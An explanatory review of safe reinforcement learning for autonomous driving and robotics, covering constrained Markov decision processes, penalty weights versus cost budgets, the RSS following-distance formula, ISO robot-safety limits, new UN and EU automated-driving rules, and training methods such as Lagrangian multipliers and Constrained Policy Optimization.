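# Safe reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and robotics: applications of constraint-based methods and their limits

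## How reinforcement learning is given safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds explicit limits. A designer may limit how often a car collides, how closely it follows the vehicle ahead, or how much torque a robot's joint exerts, and training then looks for the best behaviour within those limits. Researchers have applied this to cars, robot arms, robot hands and walking robots, in simulation and on physical machines. The limits take several mathematical forms, some much weaker than the word "limit" suggests.

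### One car following another

In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for one of the simplest driving tasks, keeping a sensible distance from the car in front. Ten times a second, the controller reads its own car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two speeds, which together form the state. It then outputs an action, which is an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, here a neural network with a single hidden layer of 30 units.

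Training took place in a simple simulator that treats the car as a moving point. The simulator replays the lead car's speed from recordings of a Californian motorway, so the lead car never reacts to the car behind it. The recordings supplied 1,341 stretches of car following, each longer than 15 seconds. Each stretch is one training episode, in which the simulated car starts with the recorded speed and gap and drives until the recording ends.

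After every step the simulator returns a reward, a number that grades the step. Zhu and colleagues built theirs from three terms:

- Safety depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The term is log(time to collision / 7) below 7 seconds and zero otherwise, so it plunges as a crash approaches.
- Efficiency depends on the headway, the time in seconds by which the follower trails the lead car. The term peaks at about 0.65 near a headway of 1.3 seconds, a figure taken from the recorded drivers.
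- Comfort subtracts a scaled square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones. The reward therefore defines good driving. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a controller with the same state and action, but its reward measured how closely the car reproduced the recorded human trajectory, so the controller was trained to imitate human driving.

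This reward sets no hard limit on time to collision. If a car is at the ideal headway but closing fast enough to hit the car ahead in 5 seconds, the safety term is log(5/7), or about −0.34, and the efficiency term is +0.65, so the step still earns a positive reward if the ride is smooth. The two terms cancel only at about 3.7 seconds to collision. Of the trained policy's minimum times to collision, 8% were under 5 seconds, compared with 35% for the human drivers. This is a real improvement, but Zhu and colleagues did not choose the 8% figure. It resulted from the three reward weights, which they had all set to 1.

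### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events and stays separate from the reward. Often the cost is simply 1 at a step where something unsafe happens and 0 elsewhere. Writing π for the policy, rₜ for the reward at step t and cₜ for the cost, the problem is:

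maximise over π: E[Σ rₜ], subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over the steps of an episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the budget, the largest average total cost the designer allows. A policy that exceeds the budget is unacceptable, however much reward it earns. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. In the car-following example, the cost could be 1 for a collision and d could be 0.01 collisions per episode, a limit that an engineer and a regulator can debate because its unit is concrete.

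*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the constrained MDP framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. For a modest number of states and actions with known probabilities, linear programming solves the problem exactly. Camera images and joint angles have too many possible values to list in a table, so methods that handle them have to use neural networks instead. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a substantial literature on the tabular and linear cases but calls the deep-learning version relatively new. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which proposed that the field adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements.

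### Why not simply penalise collisions?

The simpler method, and still a common one, subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained learning, explains the difference in terms of money. A self-driving car earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed penalty, the designer picks the fine and finds out the collision rate afterwards. With a budget, the designer picks the collision rate, and training moves the fine up or down until the car meets it. (The moving fine is the Lagrange multiplier of constrained optimisation.)

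The right penalty for collisions is hard to choose before training. Suppose training can produce only two policies: a brisk one that gets a reward of 10 per episode and collides in 3 episodes out of 100, and a cautious one that gets 7 and never collides. With a penalty of w per collision, the brisk policy averages 10 − 0.03w per episode, which beats the cautious policy if w is below 100 and loses to it if w is above 100. The threshold depends on the two policies' rewards and the brisk policy's collision rate, which nobody knows before training. Ray and colleagues make the general point that no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty weight that a designer could check in advance.

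In the same example, a designer who accepts one collision in 100 episodes cannot get that rate by setting a penalty, because every penalty below 100 gives three collisions in 100 episodes and every penalty above 100 gives none. A limit of 0.01 collisions per episode does achieve it. The agent then uses the brisk policy in a third of the episodes, chosen at random, and earns an average reward of 8. Altman's theory allows for such a policy, since the best policy under constraints may have to randomise.

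Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same failure can occur along a smooth curve. They minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1, which has the solution x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x, which is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which meets the constraint but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No value of c gives arcsin ε. Neural networks are also non-convex, so a designer cannot assume that a suitable penalty weight exists.

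Where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, halving a network's parameters with a penalty took seven complete training runs by trial and error. In a classification task with a target of 70%, they tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude and none came within a percentage point of it, though they grant that a finer search might have succeeded. Both examples involved classifiers, but weights in the driving literature are also picked by hand. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) sets weights of 0.5 for the gap and 0.004 for jerk, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 1 for every term. Neither choice is wrong as such, because the terms have different scales and a weight is meaningful only within its own formula.

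A reward function can score dangerous driving above not driving at all. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the scores that nine published reward functions assign to two drives, one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score. The paper also calculates, for each function, the collision rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Even under the strictest function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still score at least as well as staying parked. Only one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

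Researchers keep collision penalties low because the policy crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty at that stage teaches the car not to move. The penalty weight therefore has to grow as the driving improves. A collision budget with a penalty that adjusts automatically seems to suit this need. Knox and colleagues instead propose setting the true weight from society's tolerance of risk, starting training below it and raising it gradually. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned by trial and error.

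The choice between a penalty and a constraint therefore depends partly on what the designer is limiting. Jerk is a matter of preference, with no obvious threshold, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty suits such quantities better. Limits on collision rate or torque are requirements, so they are better written as constraints.

The designer must also decide what counts toward the budget. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the main automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, contain no definition of safety that a designer could write into a reward. The same problem arises when writing a cost function. If the cost counts only collisions, a near miss and a pass at a safe distance both cost zero. Critics have said for this reason that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues answer that a cost for striking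 a human makes sense whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They offer this easier transfer between tasks as a conjecture, and it would not correct a cost function that was wrong to begin with.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The constraint in the CMDP formula is called an expected-cost constraint because it applies to an average. A limit of 0.01 collisions per episode permits an average of one collision per 100 episodes, or 10,000 across a fleet that drives a million episodes. The average also doesn't show the conditions in which collisions happen. If it rains heavily in one episode out of 100, a policy that crashes once in each of those episodes and in no others meets the limit exactly.

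A per-step constraint is far stricter because it requires the cost to stay below its limit at every moment of every run. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of minimum distance to other vehicles and joint torque, where exceeding the maximum even once can damage a robot beyond repair. There are also intermediate forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) compares seven formulations, including a chance constraint, which bounds the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, and a constraint that keeps the total cost of every episode, not just the average, within the budget.

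Per-step constraints vary greatly in difficulty. A torque limit is easy to respect if the controller sets the torque directly, since it can cut off any command above the maximum. A limit on following distance is harder to respect. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 37.5 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle, it has not yet broken any limit on distance, but every available action leads to a crash. To keep such a limit, the controller has to look several seconds ahead and avoid situations from which it cannot recover.

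### Where a limit can be enforced

Engineers can build a safety limit into the training objective, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). They can also add a run-time filter, which checks each action and replaces any that would break the limit. If the machine trains in the physical world, they can restrict what it tries while it explores.

These options require different knowledge about the world. The training objective requires only a signal each time an unsafe event happens, so training has to include unsafe events, preferably simulated ones. A run-time filter requires a model of where each action could lead over the next few moments, including what nearby people and vehicles might do. Exploration on the physical machine requires some knowledge, before the first trial, of which states and actions are safe. A designer can combine all of these options.

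The last option matters because a policy that is safe once trained may have behaved unsafely during training. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training and could hit anyone standing nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect people, but this isn't possible for a car learning in traffic. If the training takes place in a simulator, early crashes harm nobody, and only the finished policy has to be safe.

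Ray and colleagues measure both the policy's average cost per episode and the cost rate over the whole of training. Suppose a car trains for 10,000 episodes and collides in half of the first 1,000 and in one out of 100 after that. The final policy meets a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode, but the whole run produced 590 collisions, or 0.059 per episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can also make training look safer than it was, because a long run dilutes a bad start. Over a million episodes, the same car would average 0.0105 collisions per episode, even though it still had 500 collisions in the first 1,000.

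Wachi and colleagues list which methods have a proof of safety during training and which have one only for the finished policy. For limits that do not change over time and must hold with certainty at every step, seven of the eight methods in their table have both proofs. The widely used deep-learning methods for expected-cost budgets have neither, so the only way to check whether a policy stays within its budget is by running it and measuring its costs.

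## What must be kept safe on the road and around a robot

A constrained Markov decision process needs at least one cost and a budget for it. Most safety standards and vehicle regulations govern a company's analyses, tests and records, and contain few numbers that training could use for either. The numbers they do contain are mostly distances, speeds and forces, which convert well into per-step constraints.

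### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a dead chip or a software bug. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains that the standard defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which set targets for how rarely hardware may fail and procedures for specifying, writing and testing software. At the strictest level, D, the usual target is fewer than 10 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. A driving policy does not affect how often hardware fails, but its training can include failures. For example, the simulator can black out a camera in some episodes, and the cost function can count any collision that follows.

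A car with no faults can still crash because its software makes a bad decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, call freedom from faults functional safety and sound decision-making nominal safety. In 2017, they wrote that no standard covered the nominal safety of automated vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Under the standard, manufacturers have to search for such conditions and reduce the risk from them. This search gives developers a list of conditions to simulate in training, preferably with a separate risk limit for each, since an average across all conditions can hide a dangerous one.

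ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to machine learning in vehicles, including the choice of training data. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. None of the four standards gives a collision rate or following distance that a designer could use directly as the limit in a constraint.

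### The UN and EU rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulations, lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement between countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

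UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but the machine-written summary attached to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date.

To turn the comparison with a human driver into a limit on the policy's collision rate, the designer would have to estimate how often an idealised driver would collide on the same roads and in the same weather. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the draft's benchmark as a driver who is both competent and careful, whereas accident statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

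The drafters deliberately included few numbers. Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. China's representative said her country's regulation would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions. One of the few figures appears in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment that puts a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared into a table on fallback, the system's response when it can't continue driving normally.

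The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they allow only small series, which Europalov, a Norwegian register of EU law, puts at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cap for one use, automated valet parking. Committees of the European Parliament have also backed mutual recognition of national permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles. A plenary vote on the Parliament's negotiating position should follow in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

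### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to supply the missing numbers. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It starts from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given, not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

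For the first rule, they ask how far back a car must stay so that it can stop in time even if the car ahead brakes hard. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the lead car's. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the lead car brakes at no more than B. The minimum gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

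or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

- During the response time, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres at its starting speed.
- Acceleration during the same half second adds ½ × 3 × 0.25, or about 0.4 metres.
- The car is now travelling at 31.5 metres per second, and braking to a stop takes 31.5² / 8, or about 124 metres.
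- The lead car also moves forward while it brakes, by 30² / 16, or about 56 metres, which the formula subtracts.

The total is about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving. Nearly all of it comes from the difference between the two braking distances, so the assumed braking rates largely determine the answer. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the example | Minimum gap |
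|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 64 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 139 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 42 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 21 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 111 m |

The true braking limit of the car in front is unknown, so the rear car has to use an assumed value. Assuming harder braking covers more real cases but makes the rear car drive very defensively. At the extreme, it treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic stops flowing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which they accept could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

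The car-following controller of Zhu and colleagues shows how far a learned policy can be from such a limit. Its reward peaks near a headway of 1.3 seconds, which is 39 metres at this speed, and it can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. With the other values unchanged, the formula requires about 125 metres for a car with that braking limit. A gap of 39 metres is enough only if the lead car never brakes harder than about 3.2 metres per second squared. Human drivers keep similar gaps because the car ahead rarely makes an emergency stop.

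*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that real roads vary too much for one set of values. The safe gap is so much longer on an icy hill than on flat, dry pavement that few people would want a car that always kept the longer one. If the rear car in the example were on ice and could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the lead car was on a dry patch and could still brake at 8, the minimum gap would be 455 metres. The paper adds that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules.

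RSS also specifies what a car must do once the gap is too short. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts in a safe situation, and whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the required response returns it to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. Each nearby vehicle sets a separate limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all, so the method needs little computation even in dense traffic.

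A designer could use the formula in training by charging a cost of 1 at each step where the gap is below d. That would penalise the policy whenever another driver cut in ahead of it, even if the policy could not have prevented this. A cost for failing to brake as RSS requires is fairer, and it fits the purpose of RSS, which is to limit the accidents a car causes rather than all those it is involved in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no car on the road can rule out every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it.

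When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, but RSS requires gentler braking from the car travelling in the correct direction. With both cars at 15 metres per second, the same response time and acceleration, and braking of 3 metres per second squared for the car in the correct direction and 4 for the other, the minimum gap is about 95 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, analyses same-direction and opposite-direction driving separately and assumes that a car stops fully before changing gear to switch between them.

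### Robots near people

ISO 10218 is the central standard for factory robots. ISO (2025) describes its first part as covering the robot as an incomplete machine, since much of the danger depends on the tool and the workplace, which the second part covers. The standard excludes medical robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover a robot hand learning to unload a dishwasher at home. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

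The contents list published by ISO has separate clauses for monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, and restricting the robot's range of motion. It also lists two ways for a robot to work close to people without a fence. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. With power and force limiting, contact may happen but must not cause injury.

The formula for separation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification whose content ISO has since moved into the second part of ISO 10218. At any moment, the distance between person and robot must be at least:

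S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is how far the person can walk before the robot stops, normally at an assumed 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures their speed. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and Z combines the measurement errors in the positions of the person and the robot.

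Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person can walk 0.8 metres in that half second, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres during it. With 0.35 metres for C and Z together, the required separation is 1.45 metres. At half the speed and the same braking rate, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds after reacting, and the required separation falls to 0.93 metres. A policy can therefore meet the constraint by slowing down as someone approaches instead of stopping at a fixed line.

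The formula resembles the RSS distance but makes a more pessimistic assumption about the other party. It assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it stops, whereas RSS subtracts the distance the lead car covers while braking.

If a robot is allowed to touch people, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure on each part of the body, based on measurements of when contact begins to hurt. When a robot presses a person against something solid, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. A brief bump that pushes the chest away may reach twice the clamping limit, but the face has no such allowance. A tool with a 1-square-centimetre tip that pushes on the breastbone with 140 newtons meets the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre.

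Force appears only after contact, which is late for a controller to react. The specification therefore includes a model that converts the force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body as a mass on a spring:

maximum speed = F / √(μk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the combined effective mass, mM / (m + M), where m is the body part's mass and M is the robot's effective mass. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A robot with an effective mass of 20 kilograms may then hit the chest at no more than about 0.49 metres per second. A speed limit is a much more convenient constraint for a learned policy than a force limit, because the controller can check the robot's speed before contact.

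These limits protect people only if the equipment that enforces them works. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to meet performance level d, or between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. This figure applies to the sensors, logic and brakes that enforce a limit. The 2025 edition covers individual safety functions in a mandatory annex. If a learned policy that makes ten decisions a second had to meet performance level d directly, it could make at most one dangerous decision in 36 billion. This gives engineers a strong reason to let a separate component enforce the limit.

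The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A learned policy for moving boxes does not fall into that category merely because it is learned, if a conventional controller monitors speed and distance.

Stopping can make a walking robot dangerous, although most of these rules assume that stopping makes a machine safe. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and cut the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. An ISO group has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A designer of such a robot might need a cost for falling and an additional limit on where it may fall.

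### Limits that protect the machine

Robot manufacturers publish limits on the position, speed and torque of each joint. On the Franka Emika Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, the first four joints may exert up to 87 newton-metres and the last three up to 12. A policy that exceeds these limits can damage gears or trigger an automatic stop mid-task.

The limits on a joint's position, speed and acceleration interact. The first joint of the Panda may turn at up to 2.175 radians per second and slow down at up to 15 radians per second squared. From full speed, it needs 2.175² / 30, or about 0.16 radians (9 degrees), to stop. If it is moving at full speed toward the end of its range and is 5 degrees away, it is within both its speed and position limits but will overrun. The position limit therefore has to be enforced as a speed limit that tightens near the end of the range.

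Joint limits are the easiest requirements in this field to formulate, because the robot itself measures the relevant quantities many times a second. However, they do little to protect the robot's surroundings. For example, a gripper can crush an egg while staying far below its torque limit.

### Requirements that resist a number

The safe grip force depends on the object. A designer can set one limit for eggs and another for steel bolts, but the robot then has to recognise what it is holding, and a cracked glass looks much like a sound one. The robot also needs a minimum force, because it will drop the glass if it grips too loosely. A single cautious limit for all objects would leave it unable to lift the heavy ones. Assigning a cost to breakage removes the need for a force limit, but the policy then has to break things in training to learn from that cost.

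It is even harder to write a rule for courtesy to other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car changing lanes must never make anyone else adjust their speed. The rule is precise and easy to check, but they consider it useless because a car that obeyed it would wait for enormous gaps and block traffic. A usable rule has to permit some inconvenience, and how much is acceptable depends on local custom and traffic. The UN working group has the same difficulty with the phrase "unreasonable disruption of traffic", which it has been explaining in a separate guidance document, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

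Many traffic rules also have exceptions. A car must not cross a solid line, except perhaps to pass a broken-down lorry, and it must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves it through. A designer can set the cost to 1 when the car crosses the line and no exception applies, but this cost is correct only if the car perceives the scene correctly. If the car mistakes a queue of traffic for a row of parked vehicles, the exception appears to hold, and the policy can drive into the opposite lane at zero cost.

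Sometimes one rule must give way to another, as when a car has to leave its lane to avoid a child. Separate budgets for lane crossings and collisions don't express that priority. If a policy has used up its allowance for lane crossings but not its allowance for collisions, the constraints would in theory favor staying in the lane. The designer can reduce the problem by setting a generous lane budget, but this also permits crossings when there is no emergency.

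### Inferring constraints from human drivers

If nobody can write such rules down, a program might learn them from people who already follow them. This approach, called inverse constrained learning, takes recordings of human driving and looks for limits that would explain what the drivers did and avoided. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to inD, a dataset of drone recordings of vehicles at urban intersections.

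DRIVE breaks each recording into transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states described by features such as speed, acceleration and distance to nearby vehicles. It fits a function φ that should be near zero for transitions typical of human drivers and higher for others, with the probability of a transition proportional to exp(−φ). The learned constraint is φ ≤ 0.05. A convex planner, an optimiser that solves a restricted class of problems efficiently, then looks for a fast route that meets this constraint. The route must also keep speed to at most 13.9 metres per second, acceleration to at most 5 metres per second squared and the gap to the vehicle in front to at least 10 metres.

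Geng and colleagues trained the system on one inD recording, track 00, and also tested it on track 01, which holds 385 trajectories. They compared it with reinforcement learning that uses constraints inferred from the recordings, with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains a policy under a cost budget, and with beam search, which tries many action sequences. The table gives violation rates on track 01, and its "convex planner" row appears to be DRIVE.

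| Method | Speed and dynamics | Collision | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex planner | 5.84% | 3.31% | 0.08% |
| Reinforcement learning with inferred constraints | 5.25% | 3.28% | 0.06% |
| CPO | 5.61% | 3.45% | 0.08% |
| Beam search | 32.22% | 3.83% | 0.00% |

The paper's main result is a 0.0% violation rate for the learned constraint. This holds on track 00 and roughly holds on track 01 after rounding to a whole percentage. But every method scores close to zero on that measure, including beam search, which breaks the speed and dynamics limits in almost a third of cases. The paper also claims that DRIVE has the lowest mean violation rate, but its results show a lower mean for CPO on both tracks (1.64% against 1.81% on track 00, and 3.05% against 3.08% on track 01). The difference on track 01 is too small to matter, but neither difference supports a claim that DRIVE is safer.

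The larger problem is that φ is both the constraint on the planned trajectories and the test of whether they meet it. A score of 0.0% means that the trajectories satisfy a function that the same system learned, and that function could be wrong. On two other sets of recordings, from motorways and roundabouts, the trajectories again never violate the learned constraint, but they violate the collision constraint in 4.58% and 4.70% of cases. These are probably not all crashes, since the paper defines the collision constraint as the 10-metre gap to the vehicle in front. Even that gap is lenient, because at 13.9 metres per second the RSS formula requires about 25 metres with the earlier example's values.

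Recordings also contain only what drivers did, with no examples marked as forbidden, so the method needs some way to raise φ for everything else. The normalising term in a probability formula normally does this, because making some transitions more likely makes the rest less likely. Geng and colleagues write that term as a constant. Taken literally, their objective would be best satisfied by φ = 0 everywhere, a constraint that permits any manoeuvre. Their software may well handle this differently, but every method had a near-zero violation rate, which is what a very permissive constraint would produce.

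Even a constraint that fits the recordings perfectly would reproduce the drivers' habits, good and bad. The drivers in Zhu and colleagues' motorway recordings often came within 5 seconds of a collision, and a constraint inferred from them would allow this. A learned constraint can also be too strict. Emergency stops are rare, so a set of recordings may contain no braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. A constraint learned from it could then forbid a full emergency stop, even when a child steps into the road.

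## Limiting expected cost during training, and the results in driving

After choosing a cost and a budget, a designer needs a way to train a policy that stays within the budget. Most driving research uses a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty for unsafe events. The main alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, checks each planned change to the policy against the budget. Both methods constrain expected cost.

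### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. If R is the policy's average total reward per episode, C its average total cost, d the budget and λ the multiplier, training tries to maximise:

R − λ(C − d)

When λ is 0, cost has no influence. When λ is 2, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. Each round of training has four steps:

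1. The policy drives a batch of episodes in the simulator, which records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The program averages the total reward and total cost per episode. It also trains two critics, which are neural networks that predict how much reward and how much cost will follow from a given state and action.
3. The program shifts the policy towards actions for which predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost is high.
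4. The program changes λ to λ + η(C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast λ moves.

A program may update the multiplier λ less often than it updates the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new value. Suppose the budget is 5, the step size is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. The table shows three successive updates to λ.

| Measured cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | New λ |
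|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 7 | +0.35 | 1.60 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.10 | 1.50 |

By the third adjustment the policy is within its budget, but λ is still higher than it was after the first. The multiplier is a running total of past overruns, so it stays high after the cost has fallen below the limit. If the cost remained at 3, λ would need another 15 adjustments to return to zero, and in the meantime the car would drive more slowly than the budget requires. Eventually λ falls too low, the policy takes more risks, the cost rises above 5 and the cycle starts again.

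Because of these swings, the cost averaged over training can be close to the budget even though many individual policies exceed it, so a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets an unsafe policy. A smaller step size makes the swings gentler but leaves the policy over budget for longer at the start. With a step size of 0.005, for example, the first adjustment would raise λ only to 0.125.

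In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, called PID control. The letters stand for the three terms that make up the new multiplier:

- The proportional term depends on the current overrun.
- The integral term is the running total that the plain method already uses.
- The derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, and is zero when the cost is falling.

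Take the same three costs, with weights of 0.05 on the first two terms and 0.1 on the third. The multiplier goes to 2.50, then 1.95, then 1.40. It reacts harder to the first overrun and relaxes sooner once the cost is under budget. If the next measured cost is 5, the plain multiplier stays at 1.50 because the policy is exactly on budget. The PID version rises to 1.70, since the cost has gone up by 2 and may be about to overshoot. (In a real run the costs themselves would also differ, because the policy would have responded to the different weights.)

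PID control has three weights to tune instead of one, and it can't correct a bad measurement. If a dangerous policy happens to have no collisions in a batch, all three terms respond as if it were safe.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. Before each update, the program solves a small optimisation problem. Writing Δ for the change in the policy network's parameters, the problem is:

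maximise g·Δ, subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ

Here g is the slope of the reward, b is the slope of the cost, and c is the current cost minus the budget. The first condition is the linearised constraint, which treats the cost as linear near the current policy. The second is the trust region, where the matrix H translates a change in parameters into a change in behaviour, and δ limits how far the new policy's choices may differ from the old one's.

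Suppose the current cost is 4, the budget is 5, and every unit of change adds 0.5 to the cost. The linearised constraint allows a change of 2 units, even if the trust region would allow 3. But the real cost is nonlinear. If it also grows by 0.2 times the square of the change, the new policy costs 5.8, which is over budget, although the linear estimate was exactly 5.

If the current cost is 8 and the program can reduce it by at most 0.5 per unit, a change of 3 units only brings it down to 6.5, so no permitted change meets the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, ignoring the reward and reducing the cost as much as the trust region allows.

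CPO's guarantee also holds only if g, b and c are correct, but the program estimates them from a limited number of runs. If a policy collides in 1 episode out of 100 and the program tests it on 50, there is a 60% chance that the program records no collisions. The measured cost is then zero. Unless the cost critic has learned from earlier collisions, the estimated slope is also zero, and the constraint no longer restrains the update.

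In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting its budget on almost every task, and that simpler Lagrangian methods were more reliable. The finding is somewhat more credible because Achiam was a lead author on both the Safety Gym and CPO papers.

Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested CPO and a variant of it on two simulated driving tasks. They compared both with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method with no cost limit. The variant runs several cars at once. It updates the policy using only data from cars for which the optimisation problem has a solution, and takes a recovery step only if there are no such cars.

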